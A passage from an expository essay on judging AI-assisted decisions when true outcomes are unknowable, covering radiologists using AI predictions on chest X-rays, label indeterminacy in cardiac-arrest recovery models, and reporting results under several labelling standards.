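In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions they looked for have no definitive test. Where a test exists, whether a patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation, so the results would again cover only a selected group of patients.

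Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to read the X-ray and history for all 324 patients. Each specialist estimated the probability that a condition was present, and the researchers counted it as present if the five estimates averaged above 50%. They state that "accuracy" in their paper means agreement with this standard, not with an unobserved truth.

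The way a panel combines its opinions can change the label. If five panel members put the probability of a condition at 95%, 90%, 40%, 40% and 40%, the average is 61% and the condition counts as present. In a majority vote it would count as absent, because only two of the five think it more likely than not. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2018) used a majority vote of three specialists. In *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2022), two radiologists read the images separately and settled their disagreements in a joint review. A joint review lets one reader point out what the other missed, but the more confident reader may also win the argument when wrong.

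By the Mount Sinai standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists moved their own probabilities towards the AI's, so they hadn't ignored it. Their readings improved when its predictions were confident and got worse when its predictions were uncertain. Access to the clinical history did improve their performance.

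The panel may have favoured the clinical history in this comparison. The specialists had read the history, so participants who also read it would tend to give assessments closer to theirs, even when the history misled everyone. But the specialists had not used the AI's predictions, so a radiologist who followed the AI in identifying a condition the panel had missed would count as wrong. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the AI itself did so well by the same standard. Agarwal and colleagues report that their results hold when the standard is constructed in several other ways, though any version based on the same readings would share this limitation.

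They conclude that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. To calculate the right weight, they used the panel to estimate how often the radiologists and the AI were wrong. If the panel is systematically wrong, the benchmark for reliance is too.

### When the labelling rule decides the answer

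Some patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest die because their doctors expect no recovery and their families agree to withdraw life support. Nobody can know whether these patients would have woken up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied 2,676 patients, of whom 1,650 died this way. The paper uses "label indeterminacy" for situations where some labels are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose among the methods of estimating them.

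Schoeffer and colleagues had unusually good data for estimating the missing outcomes. An international panel of 38 experts had reviewed patients who died after withdrawal of life support and estimated each one's chance of recovery with continued treatment. Of these patients, 1,428 had estimates from three different experts. The researchers trained ten models that differed in how they handled the missing outcomes. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawing life support. For six of the models, the table shows how many of the patients who died after withdrawal would fall at or below that threshold.

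| How the model handles patients who died after withdrawal | Assumption | Predicted chance of recovery 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Labels them all as having no chance | The doctors were always right | 52.0% |
| Adds only those whom all three experts put at 1% or less | Experts are right when they agree there is little hope | 43.9% |
| Leaves them out | They resemble the patients who stayed on life support | 30.1% |
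| Copies the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | A similar enough patient exists | 23.4% |
| Averages the three experts | The average opinion is meaningful | 6.9% |
| Takes the most optimistic expert | The optimist is right | 0.6% |

Among patients with known outcomes, each of the ten models ranked a patient who recovered above one who did not about 92% of the time. Testing the models on these patients therefore could not show which labelling rule was best for patients whose outcomes were unknown. For 323 (about a fifth) of the patients who died after withdrawal, at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%.

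The rules can give different values for the same patient. Suppose three experts rate the chance of recovery as zero, "trivial" (up to 1%) and "moderate" (10% to 25%). Schoeffer and colleagues use the top of each range, which gives 0%, 1% and 25%. The average is 8.7%, and the most optimistic rating is 25%. A model that assumes the doctors were right uses 0%, and one that requires the experts to agree leaves the patient out. Using the middle of each range would lower the average to 6%, and no data can show which choice is right.

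The same choice could determine whether advice appears to help. Suppose advice led doctors to continue life support for 100 patients like those in the table. Under the first model, 52 of them had almost no chance of recovery, so the advice caused a great deal of futile treatment. Under the last model, only about one patient had so little chance.

Officers on an admissions panel may also disagree about what the university should value. If one officer rates an applicant 9 for academic promise and another rates the same applicant 3 for contribution to the class, the average of 6 represents neither view. Schoeffer and colleagues make a similar point about experts with fundamentally different worldviews. In such cases, judging the decisions separately by each officer's standard would be more informative.

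### Reporting results under several standards

A researcher doesn't have to choose a single substitute. A reasonable procedure has four steps.

1. Report the effect on decisions, overall and by the advice given.
2. Before looking at the results, name the standards of quality and the assumption behind each. Include at least one that the developers did not use to train the tool.
3. Estimate the effect on quality under each standard, with an interval.
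4. State which conclusions hold under all of the standards and which depend on the choice.

For the Colorado trial, the results would look like this.

| Measure | Change when teams had the tool |
|---|---|
| Share of children investigated | No significant change |
| Investigations of high-scoring children | Little change |
| Hospital harm index | Down 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046) |
| Hospital admissions for injuries | Down 21% (p = 0.068) |
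| Later referrals | Down about 5%, not significant |
| Removals from home | No significant change |

The tool didn't significantly worsen any of these measures, but the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting even a 15% change in removals, so this is weak evidence that removals didn't get worse. The claim that the tool made children safer depends on accepting hospital visits as the measure of safety. The results for referrals and removals neither confirm nor contradict that claim.

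When two standards give a label to every case, a researcher can calculate how far their conclusions could differ. If advice changes a decision, the change may count as a correction under one standard and as a new error under the other, a difference of two. Apart from sampling error,

difference between the two estimated effects ≤ 2 × share of cases the standards label differently.

Suppose averaging and majority voting give different labels for 2% of X-rays. If a tool raises accuracy by 6 percentage points under one rule, it must raise accuracy by at least 2 points under the other, so the tool improves accuracy whichever rule is used. In the nurses' example, need and cost give different labels for 20% of patients, so the two estimates could have differed by up to 40 points. They differed by 16.

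Agreement between standards is weaker evidence when they come from the same source. Later referrals, later investigations and confirmed cases of abuse all begin with someone contacting the agency. If a tool's use made teachers less willing to call, all three could fall even though children were no safer.
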